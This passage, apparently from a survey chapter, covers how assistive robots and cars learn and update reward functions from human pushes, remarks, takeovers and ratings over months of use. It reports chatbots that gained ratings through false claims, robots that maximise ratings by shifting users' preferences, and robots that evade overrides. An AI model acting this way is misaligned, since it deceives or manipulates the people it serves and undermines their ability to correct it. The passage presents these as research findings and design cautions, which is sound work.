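Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any reaction as a choice from a set of options. The designer works out what the options were and maps each one to the robot behaviour it leads to, a step called *grounding*. The Boltzmann model used for comparisons then applies. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c leads to,

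P(person chooses c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The robot never has to put a value on a push or a sentence, only on the behaviour it stands for. Jeon and colleagues work through pushes, language and switching off, and a takeover fits the same pattern.

| Reaction | What the person could have done | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Push in any direction, or not at all | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
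| Takeover | Leave the car alone, or drive it themselves | The car's plan, or its path so far followed by the driver's |
| Spoken remark | Say something else | Any path that fits the remark |
| Switching off | Let the robot carry on | The path so far, then standing still |

Suppose someone switches off a feeding arm on its way to their mouth, and the software is considering two possible rewards. Freezing is worth −1 under both, while finishing the approach is worth 1 under the first and −3 under the second. With β = 1, the probability that the person switches the arm off is 0.12 under the first reward and 0.88 under the second. If the software began by considering the two rewards equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 0.88 to the second. It still can't tell whether the person disliked the speed or the angle, or stopped the arm because the phone rang.

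Remarks need more care because many behaviours fit the same words. An arm that never left the plate would literally satisfy a user who says "not so close", but a user who wanted that would probably have said "stop". Suppose "not so close" fits two behaviours equally well, delivering the food from farther away and staying at the plate, while "stop" fits only staying. One reward gives 1 for delivering and 0 for staying, and the other gives the reverse. With β = 2 and only these two remarks to choose from, the person says "not so close" with probability 0.73 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second. The arm should therefore keep delivering food, but from farther away.

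These inferences are only as reliable as the assumptions about which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that when a person could have pushed the robot or spoken to it but switched it off instead, that choice is also evidence about the objective. The same inference would be wrong for a user with paralysis who can reach only the stop switch, because that user could not have pushed the robot.

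The scheme can also easily combine reactions by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each reaction is separate evidence. If a push favours one reward over another by three to one, and a press of the stop button a second later does the same, the combined odds are nine to one. If the person was making the same complaint both times, the software has counted it twice.

### Learning from a push

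A push tells the software where the person wanted the arm at one moment. The software bends the neighbouring parts of the path smoothly to fit, keeping the start and end in place, and measures the features of the original and corrected paths. It then changes the weights by

w′ = w + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original))

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one correction. Suppose a feeding arm's reward has two features, speed and distance from the face, with weights w = (1.0, 0.3). The user pushes the arm back as it approaches. This correction changes the features from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.6), a difference of (−0.2, 0.4). With α = 0.5, the new weights are (0.9, 0.5).

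| Path | Speed | Distance from face | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Corrected | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The push makes the arm score the corrected path higher than its original one, so it will also move more slowly and stay farther away on the next bite.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, show where this rule comes from. The software looks for weights that favour the corrected path but stay close to the old ones, which means making

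w′·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)) − |w′ − w|² / (2α)

as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives the update. In the example, α has to exceed 0.4 for one push to reverse the ranking. With α = 2, the weights would jump to (0.6, 1.1), and distance would go from counting less than a third as much as speed to counting nearly twice as much. A designer who wants the arm to respond at once therefore also makes it more sensitive to an accidental knock.

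### A push the reward cannot explain

Suppose the user pushed because the spoon was tipping and soup was about to spill. Levelling the spoon happened to slow the arm and move it back from the face, so the two features changed exactly as before. The reward has no feature for tilt, so the software makes the same update. The next spoonful arrives more slowly, stops farther away and still tips. If the user pushes again, the weights move further in the wrong direction.

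Bobu and colleagues describe a robot arm with the same fault. A person pushes it away from her body, but its reward doesn't include distance from people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so it learns to stay close to the table.

Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. If a push has a probability of only 0.02 under one candidate reward and 0.01 under the other, Bayes' rule rescales these to 0.67 and 0.33, and the first reward looks like a reasonable explanation. The software compares the rewards in its hypothesis space only with one another and doesn't check whether all of them are wrong.

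The remedy of Bobu and colleagues uses the fact that people don't usually push harder than they need to. The software calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about. If the real push was much less efficient, the person was probably trying to change something else. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of joints the push can act on. For an arm with seven joints, suppose |u|² is 10. If |u*|² is 9.5, β̂ is 7, and the push was an efficient way to change speed and distance. If |u*|² is 3, β̂ is only 0.5.

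The software turns β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a feature it knows about, using earlier pushes whose purpose was known. In simplified form, the update becomes

w′ = w + αp(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original))

If p is 0.1 for the push that levelled the spoon, the weights change from (1.0, 0.3) to (0.99, 0.32), and the arm's motion barely changes.

The earlier pushes came from 12 people who were asked to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. The researchers then calculated β̂ as if the robot's model included some of these features and not others. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct. Pushes meant for features outside the model still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong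 things from some of them.

In a user study, 12 people aged 18 to 30 corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the reward lacked the feature they were correcting, the cautious method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the ordinary update, and people reported less unintended learning. When the reward had the feature, the researchers found no significant difference, so caution had no obvious drawback. But people did not rate the cautious robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The cautious method avoids learning something wrong from the correction, but it doesn't learn the missing feature, so the user still has to straighten the cup every time.

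The method also depends on people being able to push efficiently. Someone with a tremor or a weak arm may push sideways when they mean to push back, and the software would probably treat their corrections as irrelevant. A designer would have to calibrate p on pushes from the people who will use the robot arm. The software can also make the opposite mistake and treat an irrelevant correction as relevant, if levelling the spoon happens to take the same movement as backing away from the face.

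### Adding the missing feature

The user could also just say "keep the spoon level". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the list of features after a remark like this. The model first checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it. Then it infers the wider intention behind the remark and broadens any feature that is too narrow. For example, if someone tells a robot carrying coffee to keep away from a laptop, the model can extend the feature to phones and other electronics. Finally, it removes features it classifies as irrelevant.

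The developers compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE, published in 2024, only adds features. Another method starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones, and the third prompts the language model for the whole new list in a single step. The table gives results for three of seven tests in a simple grid world, scored from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

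| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Missing, too narrow and irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Removing from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Single step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In a test that gave a simulated robot arm five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. All four methods used GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better in a single step.

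Twelve people then typed their own corrections and watched the results in simulation because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. However, the researchers had told participants which behaviour to aim for, and most people share the preferences tested, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The developers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails when someone's wishes are unusual. If a user can take soup only from a tilted spoon, the model might not understand their request.

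FLEX also doesn't use language to judge how much a feature matters. If someone says "even further away from the laptop", it checks that the feature exists but doesn't raise its weight. It learns weights from demonstrations, which many users of assistive arms cannot give, although its developers say other ways of learning them would work. A person could tell the robot about tilt in words, then push the robot to set the weight on tilt.

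Even with a tilt feature, the push that levelled the spoon would change the weights on speed and distance. Bobu and colleagues found that people often change several features by accident, so they calculated β̂ separately for each one. The designer also has to prevent the language model from altering the features that fixed safety limits depend on, or a remark about soup could lead it to remove one of those features.

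### When a driver takes over

A driver who takes over rejects what the car was about to do and then demonstrates an alternative. Suppose a car is catching up with a lorry and plans to brake when the gap is 20 metres, but the driver takes over at 30 metres and brakes. The update rule for pushes would compare the two paths and give more weight to the gap.

But the driver never saw the plan. They may have thought the car hadn't detected the lorry, and so believed they were choosing between braking and a crash. The takeover is then almost no evidence of whether they prefer a gap of 20 or 30 metres. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar problem with praise and punishment, which depend on how well the robot does relative to people's expectations. After a takeover, the designer could compare the driver's path with what the driver expected the car to do, perhaps by asking them afterwards. Showing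 the car's plan on a screen would make such misunderstandings rarer.

The driver's next action can also mislead the car. They might turn off for petrol, which is a change of destination rather than a complaint. Copying how they drive is risky too. Basu, Yang and colleagues found that people tend to want a car to drive more defensively than they do themselves.

Designers also have to decide how many other actions a single correction rules out. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Anand and Saisubramanian simulate a robot that, after a correction, treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable. This is workable in a grid with four possible moves, but on a road, a driver who brakes gently hasn't shown that braking slightly harder would be wrong. Designers also can't always treat the absence of a takeover as approval, because the driver may have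 been looking elsewhere.

Some of this ambiguity disappears if people can explain themselves. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) let a user mark an unwanted stretch of behaviour and give a reason. Their highway example starts with a reward that doesn't penalise changing lanes. The user marks a stretch in which the car changes lanes more than twice in five steps, and gives the car's sideways position as the reason. The software makes many copies of the stretch, keeping that position roughly the same and randomising everything else. A neural network learns from these copies to recognise similar behaviour, and the software adds a penalty for such behaviour to the original reward.

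Gajcin and colleagues report that this corrected faulty rewards in three simulated problems. The simulated users always knew why they objected, but a real passenger may know only that the ride felt wrong. A car could still use a takeover to identify which stretch of the ride to ask about, then wait for the driver's answer before changing its weights.

### Whether people are trying to teach

A person who knows the robot is learning may exaggerate, for example by pushing its arm farther from something than they want it to be. If the robot takes that push literally, it will keep too far away, but if it assumes exaggeration when the person pushed the arm exactly as far as they wanted, it will stay too close. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied which assumption is safer, using demonstrations instead of pushes.

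In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to learn whether walking on grass is allowed. When it is, an ordinary walker takes the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 0.67. If it assumes a teacher, the belief rises to 1, which is a serious mistake if the person was just walking.

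Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in general:

teacher with a robot expecting a teacher ≥ teacher with a literal robot ≥ ordinary person with a literal robot ≥ ordinary person with a robot expecting a teacher

The first and last steps hold because the robot that expects the kind of person it is working with does at least as well as the other robot. The middle step holds because a teacher chooses what to show with the literal robot in mind, and so does at least as well with it as someone who isn't trying to teach. Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher therefore never gives a better result than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person.

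The proof alone doesn't settle which robot to build, because the two errors occur with different people. If the person is teaching, the theory still favours the robot that expects teaching. The data support the literal robot more strongly than the proof does. They came from sixty people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In one condition, people earned points only for themselves. In the other, they also earned points by showing a learner which tiles were safe. The literal robot worked out the tiles' values more accurately in the first condition. It also did slightly better in the second, but that difference wasn't significant.

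A likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. But estimating how much each person teaches didn't help, and a model that predicted people's actions better did not always infer their rewards better. A designer who has no data on how users push should probably take a push at face value and keep α small enough that an exaggerated push does little harm.

### Choosing which feedback to ask for

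A robot that can learn from several kinds of feedback can also choose which kind to request. Jeon and colleagues extend the information-gain rule to this choice, and a designer can also account for how much of the person's time each kind takes. In their simulated tests, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning the robot's estimate of it.

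Anand and Saisubramanian also take into account that people don't always answer. Their robot knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking vases. It groups similar situations together and asks most often about the groups where recent feedback showed that it was wrong. It then picks the format with the highest value of

ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n)

Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, C is the effort the format takes, and V is the mismatch that remained between the person's answers and the robot's model when the robot last used the format. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the person has answered in that format.

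For example, suppose that after ten rounds a robot can ask for approval of single actions or for corrections.

| Format | ψ | V | C | n | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.18 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 2.77 |

The robot asks for a correction, although corrections take four times the effort and the person gives one only half the time. If it had already received five corrections, it would ask for approval instead.

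In four simulated problems, this method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required someone to watch it constantly. The best order for combining formats differed from problem to problem, which is a reason to let the software choose as it goes. On a map where crossing grass damaged the grass, the robot needed about 49 moves to reach its goal while avoiding harm, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the damage.

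The method assumes that answers are accurate and that the user is always equally likely to give one. During a meal, users are less likely to answer when their mouth is full, and probably also as they tire. Anand and Saisubramanian plan to test their assumptions with users.

### Requests in people's own words

If people can say whatever they like, the robot doesn't have to choose a feedback format. An early approach, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), estimates how positive a remark is and which features it concerns, then fits the weights to those ratings. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) uses remarks that give a direction for change, such as "move farther from the stove". *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn people's comments into labels for individual moments of behaviour, and reports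 better performance than baseline methods with fewer interactions.

All three still fit a reward to what people say. In *ROSETTA* (2026), Srivastava, Wang and colleagues use language models to rewrite the reward's code after every request. One model interprets the request. In one case, someone said "no, get it to the center" after earlier asking for the robot to start farther back. The model had to identify "it" as the ball, treat the "no" as a rejection of the robot's performance and not its goal, and keep the earlier request in force. The system then divides the task into stages and writes code to reward each one. It trains robots on several versions of the reward in simulation, and the person picks the video they like best.

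Freelance workers gave the system 116 requests about simulated robot arms that moved balls, blocks and groceries. The workers were satisfied with the result 86% of the time, and the trained robots succeeded at the task as coded 87% of the time. A robot can succeed at the coded task without satisfying the person. When the researchers removed the step that interprets the request, the robots often succeeded at a task that was barely different from the old one and wasn't what the person had asked for.

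Overall, people were more satisfied with ROSETTA than with two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward. Its advantage was in handling new goals and preferences. It did not beat the earlier systems at correcting faults, which they were built to do, even though the test gave them only one round of feedback per request instead of their usual several. The results are therefore weak evidence that ROSETTA would be the best way to fix a tipping spoon. ROSETTA also has to train a new policy for each request, which is too slow for someone waiting for the next bite.

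The 35 sequences were only two to four requests long, but some faults still carried over from one request to the next. In one sequence, the language model set the target for picking up an apple ten centimetres too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The model then copied the error into the next reward, and this time the arm hovered over the apple without reaching it. The success rate and the person's satisfaction both fell to zero.

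Another person wanted a robot to let go of a ball after placing it, but the arm kept holding it above the bin through two rounds of requests. It succeeded only when the person told it to put the ball straight into the corner. Requests that depended on earlier events were also a problem, because the reward was based on little or no information about the past. When told to pause two centimetres above a ball and then continue, the most successful robots paused and never moved again. The researchers asked people to avoid such requests, so the satisfaction figure mostly excludes them.

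Over several months and dozens of requests, an old error would have many more chances to resurface. A designer could save pairs of trajectories that the user has already judged, and check after each rewrite that the new reward still ranks them correctly. This would catch an accidental change such as the apple's. But if the user has changed their mind, some of the old rankings should fail, and the designer couldn't distinguish those failures from accidental ones using the check alone.

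## Keeping the objective current over months of use

A robot that works in someone's home for months needs a routine for revising its objective as the user's wishes and circumstances change. Someone has to decide what the robot records, how much weight to give old answers, when it should ask again, and when to go back to an earlier version of the objective. Most of the evidence on such routines comes from language models and simulated users.

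### What to record

If a robot saves only its current weights, nobody can later work out which answers produced them or which of those answers are out of date. The robot should therefore save each answer or correction with its date, the behaviour the person was judging, the software version, and the situation, such as whether guests were present or the user was in bed. It should also save the date of the behaviour, because someone who complains on Friday about Monday's dinner is giving a new opinion of software that may have changed since Monday.

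Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, sort people's preferences about assistants that act unprompted into five categories: when the assistant may interrupt, which goals matter most, how much it may do without asking, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to different places and activities. They had devices such as phones and smart speakers in mind, but the categories also suit a feeding arm. If the arm's records cover only speeds and distances, a designer can't tell from them that the user has started to want fewer prompts from the arm.

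### How much an old answer should count

When the user chooses between a fast and a gentle transfer of food, each answer moves the log-odds between the two candidate rewards by 1.2 under the Boltzmann model with β = 2. Twenty gentle choices bring the log-odds to 24. If the user then comes to prefer speed, twenty fast choices only bring them back to zero, and a twenty-first is needed to reverse the ranking. At one question a day, the arm would keep using the gentle transfer for three weeks after the user's preference changed.

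The software can let old evidence fade by multiplying the accumulated log-odds by 0.9 before each new answer:

new log-odds = 0.9 × old log-odds ± 1.2

Twenty gentle choices now bring the log-odds to 10.5, and more gentle choices can never raise them above 12. Six fast choices then lower them to 8.3, 6.3, 4.4, 2.8, 1.3 and finally −0.02, which reverses the ranking.

With a factor of 0.5, two fast choices would be enough. But a person with β = 2 gets this question wrong 23% of the time, so their next two answers will both be wrong about one time in 19, while their next six will all be wrong only about one time in 6,500.

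Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the same idea to training language models. They give a comparison made at time t a weight of γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ lies between 0 and 1. In an artificial problem, they changed the preferences gradually during the middle third of 100 time steps. Training with equal weights coped badly with the change. Discounting old comparisons worked much better, and so did using only those from the latest 33 or 50 steps. Discounting needed less training than discarding, which the researchers attribute to the information that old comparisons still contributed.

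They also trained a language model on 10,000 comparisons in which the preferences switched partway through. Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20% when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, and it did no harm when there was no switch. The researchers simulated all of this drift, and none of the tests involved a robot.

For the discount, their theory recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

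where B is the total distance the preferences move, d is the number of weights and T is the number of time steps. If the preferences move four times as far, 1 − γ should double, for example from 0.05 to 0.10. A designer doesn't know B in advance. In the artificial problem, any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, so a rough guess may do. But that problem supplied 20 new comparisons at every step, far more than a tired user would.

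The designer must also choose whether evidence fades with each answer or with time. If it fades with time, the robot loses much of what it has learned while its user spends a month in hospital. If it fades only with answers, the robot's estimate stays just as certain over that month, although the illness may have changed what the user needs. Learning from pushes involves a similar choice, between a constant step size α and one that shrinks. According to *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020), a constant step size makes it easier to track a reward that changes. An arm whose α shrinks over time would respond less and less to its user's pushes.

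Fading can also erase what the robot has learned about rare situations. Suppose five answers taught the arm to move gently when the user eats in bed, bringing the log-odds to 4.9 and the belief to 99%. If the next forty answers all concern meals at the table and each one fades all of the arm's beliefs, the log-odds fall to 0.07 and the belief to 52%. The arm has then lost almost everything it learned about eating in bed, even though the user's wishes about it haven't changed.

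*Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) describes this problem in a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive, and proposes forgetting old information only where there is new information. New answers about meals at the table would then reduce the weight only of earlier answers about the same thing. The answers about eating in bed may still be out of date, so the arm could check them the next time the user eats in bed.

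### When to ask again

A robot that chooses questions by information gain stops asking once it is confident, which makes sense only if the person's wishes stay the same. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested what happens when those wishes change. Their software agents kept written notes on each user's preferences. An agent could ask about an unclear request before acting, and the user could correct it after a mistake.

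Language models simulated all the users, 40 who asked for things at home or in an office, such as their favourite drink, and 20 who shopped online. The agents first learned these users' preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed every user's preferences, let the agents learn again, and gave them a second test. Each test had 1,200 household and office tasks or 900 shopping tasks. The table shows the percentage that the agents got right.

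| What the agent had | Home and office, before change | Home and office, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory and questions beforehand | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory and corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory and both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the home and office tasks, agents that could only ask questions did worse after the change than agents with no memory at all. Their notes made the requests seem clear, so they rarely asked, although they were often wrong. Agents that received corrections recovered, and letting them ask questions too made almost no difference to their final score on these tasks. Questions mainly prevented mistakes while the agents were still learning. In the shopping tasks, however, agents that could only ask did better after the change than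 before it.

The simulated users explained what was wrong whenever the agent made a mistake, while many real users might eat the wrong snack and say nothing. The paper also proves that an agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. But the proof assumes that a single correction reveals the right action. This is reasonable if someone says they now like another drink best, whereas a choice between two transfers is much weaker evidence. An explicit statement that a preference has changed should therefore count for more than an ordinary answer.

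If a robot's confidence in its belief fades with time, it will have a reason to ask again. If log-odds of 10.5 shrink by a tenth every week without an answer, they fall to about 2 after 16 weeks, which corresponds to a belief of 0.88. Asking "fast or gentle" would then yield 0.10 bits of information, nearly half as much as when the arm was new. The robot could also ask after a hospital stay, a new medicine or several corrections in a row. It should still ask sparingly because, as Xuan and colleagues note, people who find an assistant intrusive may ignore it or switch off its proactive features.

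### Rewards that change with the situation

Some apparent changes of mind are preferences that apply only in particular situations. In an example from Liang, Kruk and colleagues, Kate's favourite drink is Coke, but she wants tea when she is sleepy. If the software recorded tea as her new favourite, it would be wrong the next time she was wide awake. Later her preference shifts from tea to coffee, and the software does need to replace an old note.

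*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) makes the reward depend on the situation by adjusting each feature to the situation before adding the features up with fixed weights. For a kitchen robot, distance from the stove might count fully when the stove is hot and not at all when it is cold. The paper's tests used simulated human responses.

A model can also switch between several complete rewards. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) notes that some earlier models let the reward change only smoothly, despite evidence that animals switch between distinct strategies. Another earlier model allowed sudden switches but ignored the build-up of fatigue or fullness. The 2026 model learns which parts of the past trigger a switch. A feeding arm might use a similar model to learn that its user wants quick bites at the start of a meal and slower ones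 later.

Even a simple switching model can react quickly. Suppose the model includes a 5% chance, before each answer, that the person has switched between wanting gentleness and wanting speed. After twenty gentle choices, the estimated probability that they want gentleness is 0.98. Three fast choices then lower it to 0.80, 0.50 and 0.23 in turn. The table compares this with the other ways of treating twenty old answers.

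| Treatment of old answers | Contrary answers needed | Chance that the next answers are all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them at full weight | 21 | Practically zero |
| Fade by a factor of 0.9 | 6 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Allow for a 5% chance of switching | 3 | 1 in 80 |
| Fade by a factor of 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 19 |

The right reward may also depend on what has already happened. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) describes how to infer *reward machines*, which track the stage a task has reached and can reward the same action differently at each stage. For example, a robot could earn points for offering a drink if the user hasn't had one for ten minutes, but lose points if the user has just refused one.

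These models are flexible enough to fit almost any record. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that infinitely many rewards may explain the same behaviour. When rewards can vary over time, it favours explanations with few switches or with features that stay the same throughout. If someone chooses gentle transfers at six meals and fast ones at the next six, the software should infer one switch rather than twelve different rewards. It still couldn't distinguish a change in the user's taste from hurrying because they had guests, unless it had recorded who was there.

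### When to undo an update

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, survey research on robots that keep learning after deployment. They separate a fast loop, in which the robot acts with fixed software, from a slow one, in which it updates that software at intervals of hours to months. For a feeding arm, this could mean changing the objective only between meals, so that its behavior doesn't change while it is bringing food to someone's mouth. They find that robots increasingly learn through small modules that engineers can remove, while the main model stays unchanged. They say every update should pass a check before the robot adopts it, because an update can change the robot faster than anyone can verify it, or destroy abilities it already had.

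One such check is whether the new objective is still consistent with the user's saved judgements. A good record also makes it easier to tell a change of mind from an accidental change in the objective. Suppose a user has recently asked for faster meals, and the new objective reverses eight of 40 saved rankings. Five of the eight compare a faster transfer with a slower one, so the user probably wanted those reversals. The other three concern the angle at which the fork approaches the face. These are probably accidents, and the robot should ask about them before adopting the update.

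The robot should undo an update at once if it breaks a fixed safety limit or if the user wants the old behaviour back. A rise in corrections is weaker evidence of a bad update, because people may need several meals to get used to a good change. The designer can decide in advance how many meals to wait. Restoring the old weights is not enough, because the robot will learn the same thing again at the next update if the answers behind the bad one still count fully. Someone has to find out what was wrong with those answers. A visitor may have pressed the buttons, for example, or the user may have been ill that week.

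Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, how burdensome the transition is, and how often updates make it less safe. They found no standard way to test robots under continuous change. They also found that existing systems don't explicitly stop an update from removing an ability that safety depends on.

### Judging behaviour after its consequences

Up-to-date answers can still mislead a robot if people give them before knowing the consequences. In work by Liang and colleagues, for example, shopping chatbots learned to win good ratings by making false claims. To address this, the researchers collect *hindsight feedback*, judgements that people give after they know the consequences.

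In training, a language model simulated what would happen after each purchase, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer saw this outcome before judging the chatbot. The outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation was sometimes inaccurate.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

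| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (buying nothing = 0) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among those who used that chatbot, the first rating did not correlate significantly with real benefit.

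These participants learned within minutes whether a product had a certain feature. A feeding arm's effects can take weeks to appear. Simulating them would require predicting how one person's neck will feel after forty brisk meals, which is much harder than checking a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture complex long-term consequences.

The arm could instead wait for the consequences, for example by asking for one rating after dinner and another the next morning. Late ratings are hard to trace to a cause, since a sore neck on Sunday could come from any of the week's meals or from a bad pillow. They are more useful for comparing two settings that the user has tried for two weeks each than for comparing single bites.

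### When the robot changes what its user wants

Hindsight feedback can still mislead a robot if the robot's behaviour has changed what the person wants. In a hypothetical example, a person who uses a feeding arm likes to choose every bite of food. If the arm lets them, they rate every week 5. If the arm starts choosing for them, they rate each of the first four weeks −10, then get used to it and rate every later week 8.

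| How the ratings count | User keeps choosing | Arm takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, each by the user's wishes at the time | 60 | 24 |
| 52 weeks, each by the user's wishes at the time | 260 | 344 |
| 52 weeks, all by the user's original wishes | 260 | −520 |
| 52 weeks, all by the user's final wishes | 260 | 416 |

The arm's software lets the user choose if it maximises the ratings over 12 weeks, but takes over if it maximises them over any period longer than 24 weeks, because the later approval then outweighs a month of objections.

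Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this problem. In their model, a robot's actions can change θ, the person's state of mind, as well as the state of the world, and each θ has its own reward function. If people rate each step as it happens, the software maximises

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

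The robot can raise this total by serving the person better or by moving them towards a θ that gives higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues study a simple model in which a person can change permanently from one state of mind to another. They prove that if the change allows a higher average rating than the robot could achieve without it, a robot that maximises ratings over a long enough period will always cause the change. The feeding example meets this condition because 8 is more than 5.

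They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in every one. The table lists six ways of limiting influence from their comparison.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Look only a short way ahead | The robot can do less, and ignores harm that comes later |
| Judge everything by the person's first wishes | The person may be stuck with wishes they have outgrown |
| Judge by the wishes they would have had without the robot | The robot can't help them improve on those wishes |
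| Forbid the robot to change their wishes at all | Almost any useful action may be forbidden |
| Treat one set of wishes as correct | Somebody has to decide which |
| Act only if every set of wishes rates the result at least as highly as having no robot | The robot may have to do nothing |

Planning only for the short term can even encourage a system to influence people. Sensational headlines, for example, attract clicks today but lose readers' trust later, so software designed to maximize immediate clicks will choose them. Judging a robot by its user's initial preferences would have protected the user in the feeding example, but it would also hold someone to a preference for silent deliveries that they formed before they met the robot.

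The last remedy in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. To apply it to the feeding arm, suppose that going without the arm is worth 0 whatever the user's wishes, and that a user who has grown used to the arm choosing would rate choosing for themselves at 2 a week. Letting the user choose is then acceptable because it scores above 0 by both their original wishes (5) and their new ones (2). Taking over is unacceptable because it scores −10 by their original wishes. If the changed user would instead rate choosing for themselves at −1, neither behaviour would be acceptable, and the user would have to go without the arm.

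No formula can settle which changes in a user's wishes are acceptable, because the same numbers could describe either unwelcome influence or a rehabilitation patient who hates an exercise for a month and is then glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give examples in which a different story behind identical numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Asking the user again every month doesn't solve the problem either, because after the change they will sincerely confirm their new wishes.

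In these toy examples, the designer knows exactly how people's wishes will change. Current feeding arms plan only a bite or a meal ahead, so they have little scope to wear anyone down. But a manufacturer that tries several versions of the software and keeps the one rated best after a year is itself optimising over a long period, and may select a version that wears people down. One precaution is to save what the user said in the first week about who should decide, and show it to them before they approve a change.

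### Measuring lasting satisfaction

Overrides, disuse, later regret and interviews all provide evidence about lasting satisfaction, and each can deceive a designer in its own way.

*Overrides* are the times when a user stops the robot, pushes it or takes over. A weekly count of overrides can mislead because it depends on how often the robot is used. Suppose two users of a feeding arm each go from twelve overrides a week to two. One still eats 20 meals a week with the arm, so the rate has fallen from 0.6 per meal to 0.1. The other has gone from 20 meals to four, so the rate has fallen only to 0.5. The rate per meal can also mislead, because it falls when someone gives up correcting the arm or becomes too weak to push it. It may rise when a user trusts the arm enough to try new foods. The robot's reward shouldn't penalize overrides, because a robot penalized for them could score higher by making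 them difficult.

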